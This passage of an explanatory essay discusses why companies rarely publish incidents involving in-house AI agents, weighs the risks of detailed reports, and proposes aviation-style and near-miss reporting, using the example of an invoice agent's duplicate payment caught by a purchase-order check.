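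### Why companies rarely publish

A company that publishes an incident risks its reputation and may invite lawsuits, while the benefit goes mostly to other companies. Halamish and Tokarev add that many firms keep quiet after containing the damage quickly, and that some reverse an unwanted change and forget about it. Their evidence is conversations with Cyera's customers, and Cyera gains if people believe that most incidents stay hidden. But the explanation is plausible, and academic researchers also assume that failures caught inside organisations rarely reach the public.

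Detailed reports can also do harm. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident just to force a company to reveal confidential information. They suggest that public reports use fixed categories instead of a written account, each broad enough to contain several companies' cases. This would protect the companies but remove the details researchers need to rebuild an incident. A sensible compromise is to publish the categories and give the full record only to investigators who agree to keep it confidential.

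Pustozerova and colleagues point to aviation as evidence that companies can report more openly. European aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, require identifying details to be removed, and protect people who file reports from punishment. In-house agents vary more than aircraft, so a lesson from one company may not apply to the next. Some lessons should still carry over, because many agents run on the same few models and a test suite that shares a database with the live site is dangerous in any company.

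Near misses would be the easiest incidents to start sharing. If the invoice agent tried to pay a supplier twice and the purchase-order check stopped it, the manufacturer could describe the case to an industry group without admitting any loss. The group would learn about a fault and a control that worked, and the public catalogues contain very little about controls that worked.
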